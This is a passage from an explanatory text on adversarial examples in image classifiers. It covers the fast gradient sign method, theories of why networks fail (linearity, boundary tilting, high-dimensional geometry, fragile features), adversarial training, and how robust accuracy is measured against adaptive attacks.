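Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy call this the fast gradient sign method. (They describe the approximation as being around the parameters θ, but θ stays fixed. The approximation is around the input x, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* has it.)

The method is fast because a single run of backpropagation gives the slopes for all the pixels. Developers already use this algorithm during training to calculate how the cost depends on each parameter. The attacker keeps only the signs of the slopes.

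For logistic regression, this produces exactly the change in the worked example, which is the most damaging one possible. The approximation can still be badly wrong about how much the loss will rise. In the example, the predicted rise is 0.47 and the actual rise is 1.93, because the loss gets steeper as the score increases. The attack still succeeds because it uses only the signs of the slopes, which stay the same along the whole step.

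### Why networks behave almost linearly

In a deep network the signs could change along the way. They mostly don't, and the paper's explanation is that developers design networks to be easy to train. Training also relies on slopes. If a unit's output hardly responds to its input, backpropagation gives almost no information about how to adjust the parameters behind it. A sigmoid unit, which outputs 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for an input z, has a slope of 0.25 at z = 0 but only 0.0025 at z = 6, and small slopes shrink further when multiplied across layers.

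Developers therefore favour units that behave linearly. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input when that input is positive and 0 otherwise, so its slope is 1 for every positive input. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Even with sigmoid units, developers tune the network so that most units stay in the steep, nearly straight part of the curve. According to the paper, the linearity that makes these models easy to optimize also makes them easy to perturb.

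A network of ReLU or maxout units is piecewise linear. Its class scores are exact weighted sums of the pixels as long as the same ReLUs stay on and the same sum stays largest in each maxout unit. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy moved an image of a 4 progressively further along the signed direction and plotted a maxout network's ten class scores. The scores followed visibly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. If adversarial examples were scattered as finely as Szegedy's team had guessed, the answer would have switched repeatedly between right and wrong.

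Researchers still dispute how much the linear explanation accounts for adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its altered version lie on different linear pieces, with more bends along the signed direction than along random ones. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that the theory does not easily explain why attacks with many small steps beat a single step. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) find no consensus on the mechanism. These disputes do not affect the derivation for weighted sums. In a deep network, the single step can still succeed after crossing many linear pieces, as long as enough of the slopes keep their signs.

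### What one step did to trained models

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tried the method on several kinds of model. Most experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The others used ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. A softmax classifier computes one weighted sum per class and converts the sums to probabilities.

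| Model | Data | ε | Failure rate per ordinary image | Failure rate per altered image | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 1.6% | 99% | not given |
| Softmax without hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | not given | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 0.94% | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | not given | 87.15% | 96.6% |
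| Generative model (MP-DBM) | MNIST | 0.25 | 0.88% | 97.5% | not given |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | not given | 91.1% | not given |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | not given | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The maxout network made 94 errors on 10,000 unaltered images, the result used earlier to illustrate a binomial interval. Its failure rate on the altered images was 95 times as high, and it assigned probabilities close to 1 to its wrong answers.

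A change of ε = 0.25 is visible, but the paper defends it because each MNIST pixel essentially records "ink" or "no ink", and people read the altered digits without difficulty. Goodfellow later supported the choice of the max norm by comparing real digits. He left out the 1s, many of which look like 7s, and found that the closest pair with different labels differed by 0.76 in at least one pixel, so changing every pixel in both images by up to 0.25 cannot make them identical. By Euclidean distance, a 4 and a 9 were only 2.83 apart, whereas changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives a distance of 7. A Euclidean limit that allowed the whole attack would therefore also let an attacker turn that 4 into the 9. The ε for CIFAR-10 is on a different scale because the developers had rescaled the pixels to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

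The best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, is a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled correctly with 57.7% confidence. The pattern of signs for this photograph looks like coloured static, and GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. Adding the pattern with an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, produced an image that still looked like a panda, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The paper demonstrates this on one image and gives no failure rate for ImageNet as a whole.

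The logistic regression result is perhaps stronger evidence for the linear explanation, because depth and overfitting can't account for it. The model has only one weight per pixel and fits the data well. The most damaging change to its input is the pattern of its weights' signs, which a person would not recognise as having anything to do with 3s or 7s.

Two of the experiments tested rival ideas about the cause. One was that a generative model, which learns what real inputs look like as well as how to label them, would be harder to fool. The MP-DBM, a generative model, failed on 97.5% of altered digits, though the paper allows that another form of generative training might do better. The other idea was that each network has its own quirks, which averaging would remove. Averaging the outputs of twelve maxout networks trained with different random seeds gave little protection. An attack on the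 whole group succeeded 91.1% of the time, and images made to fool only one member fooled the average 87.9% of the time.

### Why models agree on wrong labels

The linear account also offers an explanation of transfer. Under this account, a change to an image causes a failure if it is large enough and points broadly in the right direction. That direction is similar for different models because training on similar data leads to similar weights. Goodfellow illustrates this with two logistic regression models that learned from different subsets of the 3s and 7s and ended up with weights that look much alike. If failures instead occupied tiny isolated pockets, an image that landed in one model's pocket would be unlikely to land in another's.

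Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy go further and suggest that neural networks all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. This would explain why different models often give an adversarial example the same wrong label. To test this idea, they made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and gave the ones it misclassified to a shallow softmax classifier and a shallow radial basis function network.

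The softmax classifier gave the maxout network's wrong label in 54.6% of cases, and the radial basis network did so in 16.0%. The difference is largely because the radial basis network made fewer mistakes. When the maxout network and the other model were both wrong, their labels matched 84.6% of the time for the softmax classifier and 54.3% for the radial basis network. Dividing the first pair of figures by the second shows that the softmax classifier also misclassified about 65% of the examples, and the radial basis network about 29%.

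The 84.6% fits the hypothesis well. The 54.3% is harder to interpret, because the radial basis network is meant to be the nonlinear comparison. The paper notes that this network also agrees with the softmax classifier 53.6% of the time, and takes this as a sign that the network has a strong linear component. That may be true, but the reasoning is nearly circular, since it uses agreement as evidence of linearity in a test of whether linearity causes agreement. A baseline for chance agreement would help. If two models' mistakes were spread evenly and independently over the nine wrong labels, they would agree 11% of the time, but models that favour the same labels would agree more often by chance. The paper claims only that linear behaviour accounts for a significant share of the mistakes that models have in common.

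### Training on the failures

Since the attack is cheap, developers can use it during training. For logistic regression, the effect has an exact formula. Write y = 1 for one class and y = −1 for the other, so that y·s is positive when the answer is right. The worst change within the limit lowers y·s by εmn, and the cost of an attacked example becomes

ln(1 + exp(εmn − y·s)).

The paper's formula places y differently and is correct only for y = 1. In the worked example, εmn is 3.92, so no change of up to 0.1 per pixel can change the classification of a 3 with a score below −3.92. εmn matters less as training moves scores further from zero.

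This distinguishes the method from weight decay, an older technique that adds a penalty to the training loss based on the size of the weights. The form of weight decay that penalises m keeps shrinking the weights even when the model already classifies every example by a wide margin. On deep networks it also overestimates what an attacker can do. When Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy applied it to the first layer of a maxout network, a coefficient of just 0.0025 kept the network at more than 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but brought no benefit.

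In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", adversarial training of a deep network means minimising the average of two losses, one on each ordinary image and one on the same image after a signed step with ε = 0.25. The step is recalculated as training goes on, so the altered images always target the current version of the network.

Adversarial training lowered the maxout network's failure rate on ordinary test images from 0.94% to 0.84%, or 10 fewer errors in 10,000. Chance alone could produce a difference of that size between two independent test sets, although here the networks were tested on the same images. The researchers then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. The larger network failed on 1.14% of test images without adversarial training and on an average of 0.782% over five runs with it, which was level with the best published result for methods that don't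 use the arrangement of the pixels.

On altered images, the failure rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the new network's average confidence in its remaining wrong answers was still 81.4%. Altered images made for the original network fooled the new one 19.6% of the time, and images made for the new network fooled the original 40.9% of the time. All these figures are for the one attack that the new network had trained against, and attacks that used more computation later defeated the new network.

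As a control, they trained networks on random noise of the same size. A network trained on images in which each pixel moved up or down by ε at random still failed on 86.2% of signed-step images. Another, trained with noise drawn evenly between −ε and ε, failed on 90.4%. Random noise helped so little because it barely changes the score. In the worked example, random changes of 0.1 per pixel shift the score by about 0.14, so a model can learn to handle thousands of them even if none shifts the score by as much as 3.92. Developers who train and test with random noise could easily conclude, wrongly, that their model is robust.

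### Resistance at the cost of accuracy

The radial basis function network was the only model in the table that behaved differently. Its units compare the input with a stored template. In the simplest version, the probability of a class is exp(−β‖x − μ‖²), where μ is the template, ‖x − μ‖ is the input's Euclidean distance from it, and β sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. This probability falls in every direction away from the template, whereas a weighted sum keeps growing as the input moves in the direction of its weights.

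The network still misclassified 55.4% of altered digits, but its average confidence in those answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy regard low confidence as the right response to an input the model cannot interpret. This could make a system safer, because it can refuse to act on low-confidence answers. However, the averages do not show how many errors a given confidence cut-off would catch or how many correct answers it would reject.

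The comparison may also make the radial basis network look more robust than it is. The attack depends on the assumption that the model is nearly linear, so it can fail against a strongly curved model that is still vulnerable, as Šrndić and Laskov found with their PDF detector. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) relies on the same assumption when it measures how linear a network is by how much accuracy the network loses under the fast gradient sign method.

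The main drawback is that template matching generalises poorly. A digit shifted a few pixels sideways is far from its template, though any reader would still recognise it. The authors tried to combine the two approaches in deeper networks with quadratic units, but every model curved enough to resist the attack had a high error rate on its own training data. They conclude that making a model linear enough to train conflicts with making it nonlinear enough to resist the attack, though better training algorithms might one day remove this conflict.

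### Test accuracy and understanding

The authors also tested models on 10,000 images of random noise, which belong to no class, and counted an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above 50%. A maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the images, with 92.8% average confidence, and a shallow softmax classifier did so on 59.8%. The radial basis network made no such errors. A linear score tends to become more extreme as an input moves away from the training data, so these models are often most confident about inputs that least resemble that data.

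Training could remove all the errors on random noise. But adding a signed step to the noise brought them back, and the training did not improve accuracy on real digits.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy conclude that a model can label the test data correctly without understanding the task. They compare it to a Potemkin village, a row of painted fronts that looks real from the road. Goodfellow prefers the story of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but had learned to read the questioner's body language. Clever Hans would have passed any test in which the questioner knew the answer, however many sums it contained. "Understanding" is a vague word for a safety argument to rest on. In practice, a test shows only that whatever the model relies on works for inputs like those in the test. It doesn't identify what the model relies on, or when that will stop working.

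*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that deep networks don't have to fail in this way. Unlike a shallow linear model, a deep network can hold its output constant around each training image and still give different answers for different images. By the universal approximation theorem, a network with even one hidden layer can represent any continuous function as closely as we like if the layer has enough units, and that includes functions that resist every small change. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a function. Ordinary training rewards correct answers on the training images but doesn't reward resistance to small changes. The paper leaves open whether better training methods can fix this or whether the model families themselves are flawed.

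## Whether higher accuracy removes adversarial examples

Image classifiers make far fewer errors on ordinary test data than they did in 2013. If adversarial examples resulted from those errors, they would become rarer as accuracy improved, and someone judging a vulnerable model could reasonably wait for a more accurate one. Researchers still dispute what causes adversarial examples, so it is unclear whether waiting would work.

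### Linear classifiers that resist attack

If the linear explanation is right, better accuracy won't help much, because a weighted sum can be accurate and still respond to faint patterns. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argue that this explanation is incomplete. An attacker can shift the score further when an image has more pixels, but the unaltered image's score also grows, so the shift need not become larger relative to that score.

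They tested this on the 3s and 7s of MNIST with a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. Enlarging the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels left the failure rate at 2.7% of test images. To fool the classifier on 99% of the digits, an attacker needed a Euclidean change of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

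Extra pixels alone do not make a classifier easier to fool, but they do make random testing less informative, because enlarging the digits raises the √n ratio between random and adversarial changes from 28 to 200. The linear account is therefore better at explaining why random tests miss failures than why the failures are so close.

Tanay and Griffin also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. After training on 5,000 images of each class, the classifier ignored the left half and gave the pixels on the right roughly equal weights. An attacker can change its output only by making the black half lighter than mid-grey, and by then a person would agree that the image has changed class.

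Even where linear classifiers are vulnerable, the patterns that fool them look different from those that fool deep networks. The pattern that fools a linear classifier on 3s and 7s is visible and resembles an average 3 minus an average 7, while the one that made GoogLeNet classify an image as a gibbon looks like static and is invisible when added to the image.

### Boundaries that lean towards the data

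Tanay and Griffin propose instead that the boundary between two classes can lie at a shallow angle to the data. Images vary a lot in some directions of image space and very little in others. Suppose two classes differ in overall brightness, while another measurement is almost the same for every image. A boundary that depends only on brightness leaves a wide gap on each side. A boundary tilted so that it depends mostly on the other measurement can separate the classes almost as well, because that measurement barely varies. But an attacker can cross the tilted boundary by changing that measurement slightly, which produces a point unlike any real image.

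In one calculation, the inputs have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of inputs, but the typical distance to the boundary falls to about a sixth of what it was.

Overfitting can cause this tilt. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white task with pure noise, which a classifier can only label by guessing. With regularisation, a penalty that discourages fitting every training example, the boundary tilted by only 3 degrees. Without it, the classifier labelled all the training images correctly, including the noise, but its boundary tilted by 87 degrees and barely visible changes caused it to misclassify images. On the 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation increased the tilt from 4 to 83 degrees, and the failure rate on test images was lowest at an intermediate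 level of regularisation.

They suggest that deep networks overfit in a similar way, in which case better regularisation might improve both accuracy and robustness. But when they rescaled the digits to have equal variance in every direction, the classifier became slightly more accurate and less robust, with a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ now enough to fool it.

### How close the nearest failure must be

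Boundary tilting is one way a decision boundary can come close to the data. A result from geometry shows that if a model fails on even a small fraction of noisy images, most noisy images will be close to a failure, whatever the boundary's shape.

Take one image and make many copies, adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of its n pixel values. Suppose the model fails on a share μ of the copies, where μ is below one half. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the median distance from a copy to the nearest failure is at most

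−σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The inequality makes no assumptions about the model.

The formula comes from the case of a flat boundary. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and that part is a normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. If 1% of the copies fail, the boundary must be 2.33σ from the original image, because a normal variable exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. Half of the copies have moved towards the boundary, so they are within 2.33σ of a failure. By the inequality, half of the copies must be at least this close to a failure for any other arrangement of failures with the same total probability.

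A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values, and a typical noise vector has length σ√n, or 388σ.

| Failure rate per noisy copy | Half the copies are within | As a share of the noise's length |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33σ | 0.6% |
| One in a million | 4.75σ | 1.2% |
| One in a billion | 6.00σ | 1.5% |
| About 10⁻³²⁹ | 38.8σ | 10% |

Cutting the failure rate ten-thousandfold, from 1% to one in a million, only about doubles the limit on the distance. For that limit to reach even a tenth of the noise's length, the failure rate would have to be effectively zero.

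Each of these failure rates is the share of one image's noisy copies that the model misclassifies, so the model's accuracy on ordinary test images does not determine it. The distance is also measured from a noisy copy, whereas an attacker usually starts from the original image.

### Real networks in noise

For a linear model, the starting point makes no difference, because the original image is also −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the boundary. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether neural networks behave similarly in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). For each test image, they found the noise level at which the model misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest misclassified image with projected gradient descent, an attack that changes the image in many small steps and pulls it back whenever it goes beyond the permitted distance.

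For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance to the nearest error found was close to what a flat boundary would predict. By that prediction, a CIFAR-10 model that misclassifies 1% of an image's noisy copies at σ = 0.1 should also misclassify an image about 0.23 from the original, although the noise typically moves a copy 5.54 away. For one photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". A flat boundary would put the nearest image with that label 0.246 away, and the attack found one at 0.189. It also found an image labelled "indri" only 0.024 away, so a prediction based on one kind of error can miss a much closer error of another kind.

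Large noise can therefore warn a tester that adversarial examples are nearby, but smaller noise usually can't. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, consider a flat boundary at distance ε from an image, and random changes spread evenly through a ball of radius δ around it. They prove that a random change crosses the boundary with probability at most

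½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image (n = 3,072), random changes up to ten times as long as the smallest adversarial change cross the boundary at most once in ten million tries. Gaussian noise has to be about 24 times as long as the smallest adversarial change to make 1% of copies fail, as in Ford's experiments.

Sutton and colleagues trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found adversarial examples for about 90% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image. When the changes were up to twice as long as the adversarial one, at least one of them caused a misclassification for only 0.17% of these images. This rose to 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times. On ImageNet, an attack made two pre-trained networks misclassify at least 94% of images, but random changes ten times as long caused misclassifications for no more than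 2.5% of the vulnerable ones.

The 41% is much higher than the theorem predicts. If the boundary were flat, 2,000 tries would find a failure for about one image in 5,000. Either the attack often missed the nearest failure, or the networks' boundaries curve towards the images.

Sutton and colleagues also describe a case in which the most accurate possible classifier is vulnerable almost everywhere. Each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1, and the balls' centres are only 0.1 apart. In many dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume is close to any given plane through its centre, so the two classes hardly mix despite the overlap, and a flat boundary halfway between the centres separates them well. With 10,000 dimensions and evenly spread data, the theorems give these limits:

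- The classifier fails on fewer than 2 inputs in a million.
- For all but 2 inputs in a million, a chosen change of length 0.1 can produce a wrong answer.
- Random changes of up to the same length produce a wrong answer at most about 3 times in 100,000.

As the number of dimensions grows, the classifier's accuracy and the share of vulnerable inputs both approach 100%.

### Two concentric spheres

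Users care about the failure rate over the operating distribution, not the rate in artificial noise. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) introduces a task whose operating distribution is known exactly. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the model has to tell which sphere the point is on.

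"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network with two hidden layers that was trained to distinguish points on two concentric spheres, using 50 million points without repeats. The network made no errors on 20 million test points, which by the 3/n rule supports an upper limit of 1.5 failures per ten million inputs. An attack then moved points only along their own sphere, so every altered point was still a genuine input of the same class. On the inner sphere, the attack found failures at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

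This is evidence against overfitting as the general cause, because the network never saw a training point twice. It also shows that boundary tilting cannot explain every adversarial example, since these failures lie among the data rather than outside it.

Gilmer and colleagues prove that if a model fails on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest failure is at most roughly Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. In 500 dimensions, this limit is about 0.10 at a failure rate of 1% and 0.23 at one in ten million. Networks of three designs, including one with eight layers and 29 million parameters, came close to the limit. Making them much more robust on this task therefore requires an enormous reduction in their failure rate.

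The limit no longer applies if the failure rate is exactly zero, and one model achieved that. Its units square their inputs, so its boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients. The model is right everywhere if all the coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1, and they all did when it was trained on an unlimited supply of fresh points. When it was trained on only a million points, it still made no errors on 20 million test inputs, but well over half of the coefficients were outside that range. The effects of these wrong coefficients cancel out on a typical input, but an attacker can choose a direction in which they do not.

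Training can even undo a perfect solution. Gilmer and colleagues started the model with coefficients that classified every point correctly, then continued training. After 1,000 steps, they could find adversarial examples. Training optimizes the average loss, which fell even though the worst case got worse.

Such a strict limit may not apply to real images. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of failures that covers 1% of digits, with an average distance of 6.59 from a digit to the nearest failure. For an ordinary network with a failure rate of 0.7%, that average was only 1.3. A digit classifier could therefore become much more robust without becoming more accurate.

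### Theorems of inevitability

Other proofs do not need the model to make any errors on real data. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treat images as points in a cube, with every pixel between 0 and 1. They take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube, and write U for the class's highest probability density, where evenly spread images would have a density of 1. Then a random image from that class is either misclassified or within a Euclidean distance ε of a point with another label, with probability at least

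1 − U · e^(−2πε²)/(2πε).

If U is 1, more than 99.9% of images are misclassified or have an adversarial example within a distance of 1. That distance is tiny in a cube of 150,528 dimensions, whose diagonal is 388 long.

But U = 1 means the images are evenly spread over the whole cube, so nearly all of them look like static. Suppose a class is evenly spread over images whose pixels use only the darker half of the brightness range. U is then 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 129, even though two random images from that class are typically only 79 apart. The theorem remains true, but it no longer usefully limits robustness. Neighbouring pixels in real images also tend to match, which concentrates the data further. In addition, the theorem counts any change of label as a success for the attacker, even if the altered image really belongs to the other class.

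Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on how spread out the data are. They enlarged MNIST digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels, and proved that the smallest change that can fool every possible classifier grows in proportion to the image's width. The number of pixels therefore makes no difference in itself, which agrees with Tanay and Griffin's experiment. A classifier for CIFAR-10 was much easier to fool than one for enlarged digits with about as many pixel values, probably in part because CIFAR-10 images are more varied. They call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how distance is measured.

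A model can also get around the theorem by answering "don't know" over most of the cube. An attacker could then alter images so that they fall in that region, which would make the system useless but not necessarily dangerous.

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) points out that humans seem to be robust classifiers with a low, though not zero, error rate. This is a further reason to doubt that adversarial examples are unavoidable. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends the geometric argument to convolutional networks with random weights. Because these networks are untrained, the proof shows that a network's structure can produce adversarial examples without training, but not that training can't remove them.

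### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the direction in which a model fails is often meaningful, which the geometric accounts do not require. They define a feature as any function g that turns an image into a number. For two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·g(x) is positive, so that it tends to point to the right class. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has changed each image, within the perturbation set, to make y·g(x) as small as possible. Ordinary training rewards usefulness regardless of robustness, so a model will learn a faint texture as readily as an ear or a tail if both predict the label.

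Their main experiment tested whether adversarial changes contain real information about classes. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a class for it at random, and altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then changed its label to match. To a person, most of the new training set looks mislabelled, with a picture of a dog labelled "cat", for example.

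They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and about 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they chose the new labels by a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog as a cat. A network that relied on visible shapes would then learn to label real dogs as cats and get almost everything wrong. The new network still got 43.7% of the test images right. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, the new networks got 87.9% right in the first version and 64.4% in the harder one.

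The new network must have learned something from the adversarial changes that also holds in unmodified photographs. This is hard to reconcile with Tanay and Griffin's suggestion that deep networks are vulnerable because they overfit, since patterns found only by chance in the training set would not help on new images. A little information about the visible shapes may have leaked into the random-label version, but in the fixed-rule version such information would have lowered accuracy.

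In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. A network trained normally on these images was fairly robust to adversarial examples on the original test set. A model's vulnerability therefore depends on its training data as well as the training method.

Fragile features also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, because different models trained on similar data can learn the same features. The network designs that learned most from the relabelled images were fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network. Not all adversarial examples work this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed some that did not transfer and from which a new network could not learn to classify ordinary images.

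### What better data, larger models and new training methods can change

More data should help if overfitting has tilted the boundary, especially if the new images vary in directions where the old ones did not. On the spheres, more data lowers the failure rate, but the distance to the nearest failure grows very slowly unless that rate reaches zero. If fragile features are the cause, more images of the same kind will only teach the model those features more reliably. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* interprets earlier theory as suggesting that, for inputs with n dimensions, robust learning can take up to about √n times as many examples as ordinary learning, or 388 times as many for a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

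The accounts also differ on whether larger models are more robust. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* attributes adversarial examples to classifiers that are too inflexible for their task, which implies that a more flexible model would be more robust. Tanay and Griffin worry that networks with more parameters than training images may be inherently vulnerable. In the spheres study, size made little difference to robustness among models with the same failure rate. On the fragile-features account, a larger model trained in the usual way may find more fragile features and use them to become more accurate.

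Changing the training objective is more promising. Adversarial training penalises a model for relying on fragile features, which can lower its accuracy on ordinary images if those features were useful. Ilyas and colleagues show that this trade-off is not universal, because some tasks have a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust solution that ordinary training doesn't find. Making a model more robust to one kind of change may also make it less robust to another. Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network did better than an ordinary one on noisy and blurred images, but its accuracy on images with severely altered contrast was 55%, compared with 85% for the ordinary network.

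The evidence on training with random noise is mixed. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately increased the distance to the nearest failure, but Sutton and colleagues found that it greatly reduced accuracy without significantly reducing vulnerability. On the geometric account, noise training helps only to the extent that it reduces errors on new noisy images, which is hard. One of Ford's networks classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

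If a new model makes half as many errors on ordinary test images, that is therefore little reason to expect fewer adversarial examples. It would be evidence if the old model's vulnerability came from overfitting, but overfitting does not explain the vulnerability found in the experiments with spheres and relabelled photographs.

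## Measuring failure when an attacker chooses the input

Accuracy on ordinary images is a poor guide to how a model handles adversarial examples, so developers have to attack the model themselves and count how often it fails. The count depends on what they allow the attacker to do, so they begin an evaluation by defining a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, what she may change, what she may try, and how often she may try it.

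### From threat model to robust accuracy

Most published defences are claimed to withstand a white-box attacker, who knows the model's design and all its parameters. Few real attackers know that much, but the assumption is cautious because an attacker with more knowledge can do anything that one with less can do. The threat model also defines what counts as success. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong class, while an untargeted attack may produce any wrong class. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, point out that a model that resists untargeted attacks also resists targeted ones, so untargeted attacks are the stricter test of a defence.

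The tester then chooses a perturbation set. For CIFAR-10 photographs, a common choice lets every pixel value change by up to 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and white.

The fast gradient sign method would search this set with a single step. Projected gradient descent, the usual attack, takes many smaller steps. It starts at a random point in the perturbation set B and repeats

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj_B(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵢ, y))),

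where α is the step size and Proj_B moves any image that has left the set back to the nearest point inside it. (Despite its name, the attack climbs the cost J.) Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 out of 255, so that the attacker may use any value from 92 to 108. It currently stands at 107, α is 2, and a brighter pixel would raise the cost. The step takes the pixel to 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. All the other pixels move at the same time. The attacker then recalculates the slopes at the new image, which lets her follow a curved cost that a single straight step would misjudge.

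A standard attack may fail because of some peculiarity of the defence, so testers need an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines this as an attack built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how the defence works and restricted only by the threat model. If the developers then change the defence, the attacker can adapt the attack again. The paper compares the last adaptive attack to the final run on held-out test data.

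The same paper recommends scoring each image by the attack that does best on it. Robust accuracy is then the share of test inputs that the model still handles correctly under every attack the testers tried. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on 30% of images. Either attack alone would give a robust accuracy of 70%, but if the two succeed on different images, the model handles only 40% correctly under both.

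*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, shows how robust accuracy is calculated, using 50 CIFAR-10 images. An adversarially trained network classifies 46 of them correctly. An attack using ordinary projected gradient descent leaves 29 correct, and an improved version leaves 27. A second attack then fools the network on one of those 27, so the robust accuracy is 26/50, or 52%.

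### Adversarial training since 2017

Madry and colleagues used projected gradient descent for training as well as testing, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote the aim of adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x′ in B(x) of J(θ, x′, y) ].

For each training image x, the attacker picks the altered version x′ with the highest loss. The developer then picks the parameters θ that minimize the average of these losses. With ten attack steps per image, each parameter update takes about eleven runs of backpropagation, compared with one in ordinary training.

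Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Projected gradient descent finds a high loss, but it may not be the highest, so training may produce a network on which the attack fails but other perturbations in the allowed set still cause errors. This had already happened with networks trained on single signed steps. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in several later defences that combined adversarial training with another idea. Many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training no longer found adversarial examples reliably.

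### Why attacks give only a lower bound

In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) distinguish testing, which means running the model and watching for failures, from verification, which means giving a convincing argument that it will not fail. They also distinguish ordinary inputs from inputs that an attacker has crafted, and argue that security needs verification on crafted inputs. Measuring robust accuracy tests a model on crafted inputs but does not verify it.

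Let r be the share of test images for which the model is correct on every altered version in the perturbation set. Every failure an attack finds is real, but the attack may miss others, so the measured robust accuracy R is at least r. The measured failure rate per attacked image, 1 − R, is therefore a lower bound on the true rate, 1 − r. A guarantee requires an upper bound, which only a proof or an exhaustive search can provide.

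Weak attacks always make the model look more robust than it is, and testing on more images does not reduce this error. Its size is unknown until someone builds a stronger attack. Sampling error, by contrast, can go in either direction and shrinks as the test set grows. With 10,000 test images and a robust accuracy near 74%, it is about 0.9 percentage points either way.

Any upper limit from such a test covers only the attack that the testers used, and a real attacker can use a different one. By Goodfellow and Papernot's own argument, no such test can show conclusively that a defence is strong. They overreach when they promote CleverHans, a collection of attack software, by claiming that high accuracy against one of its attacks "conclusively shows that the defense is strong".

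### Defences that failed later tests

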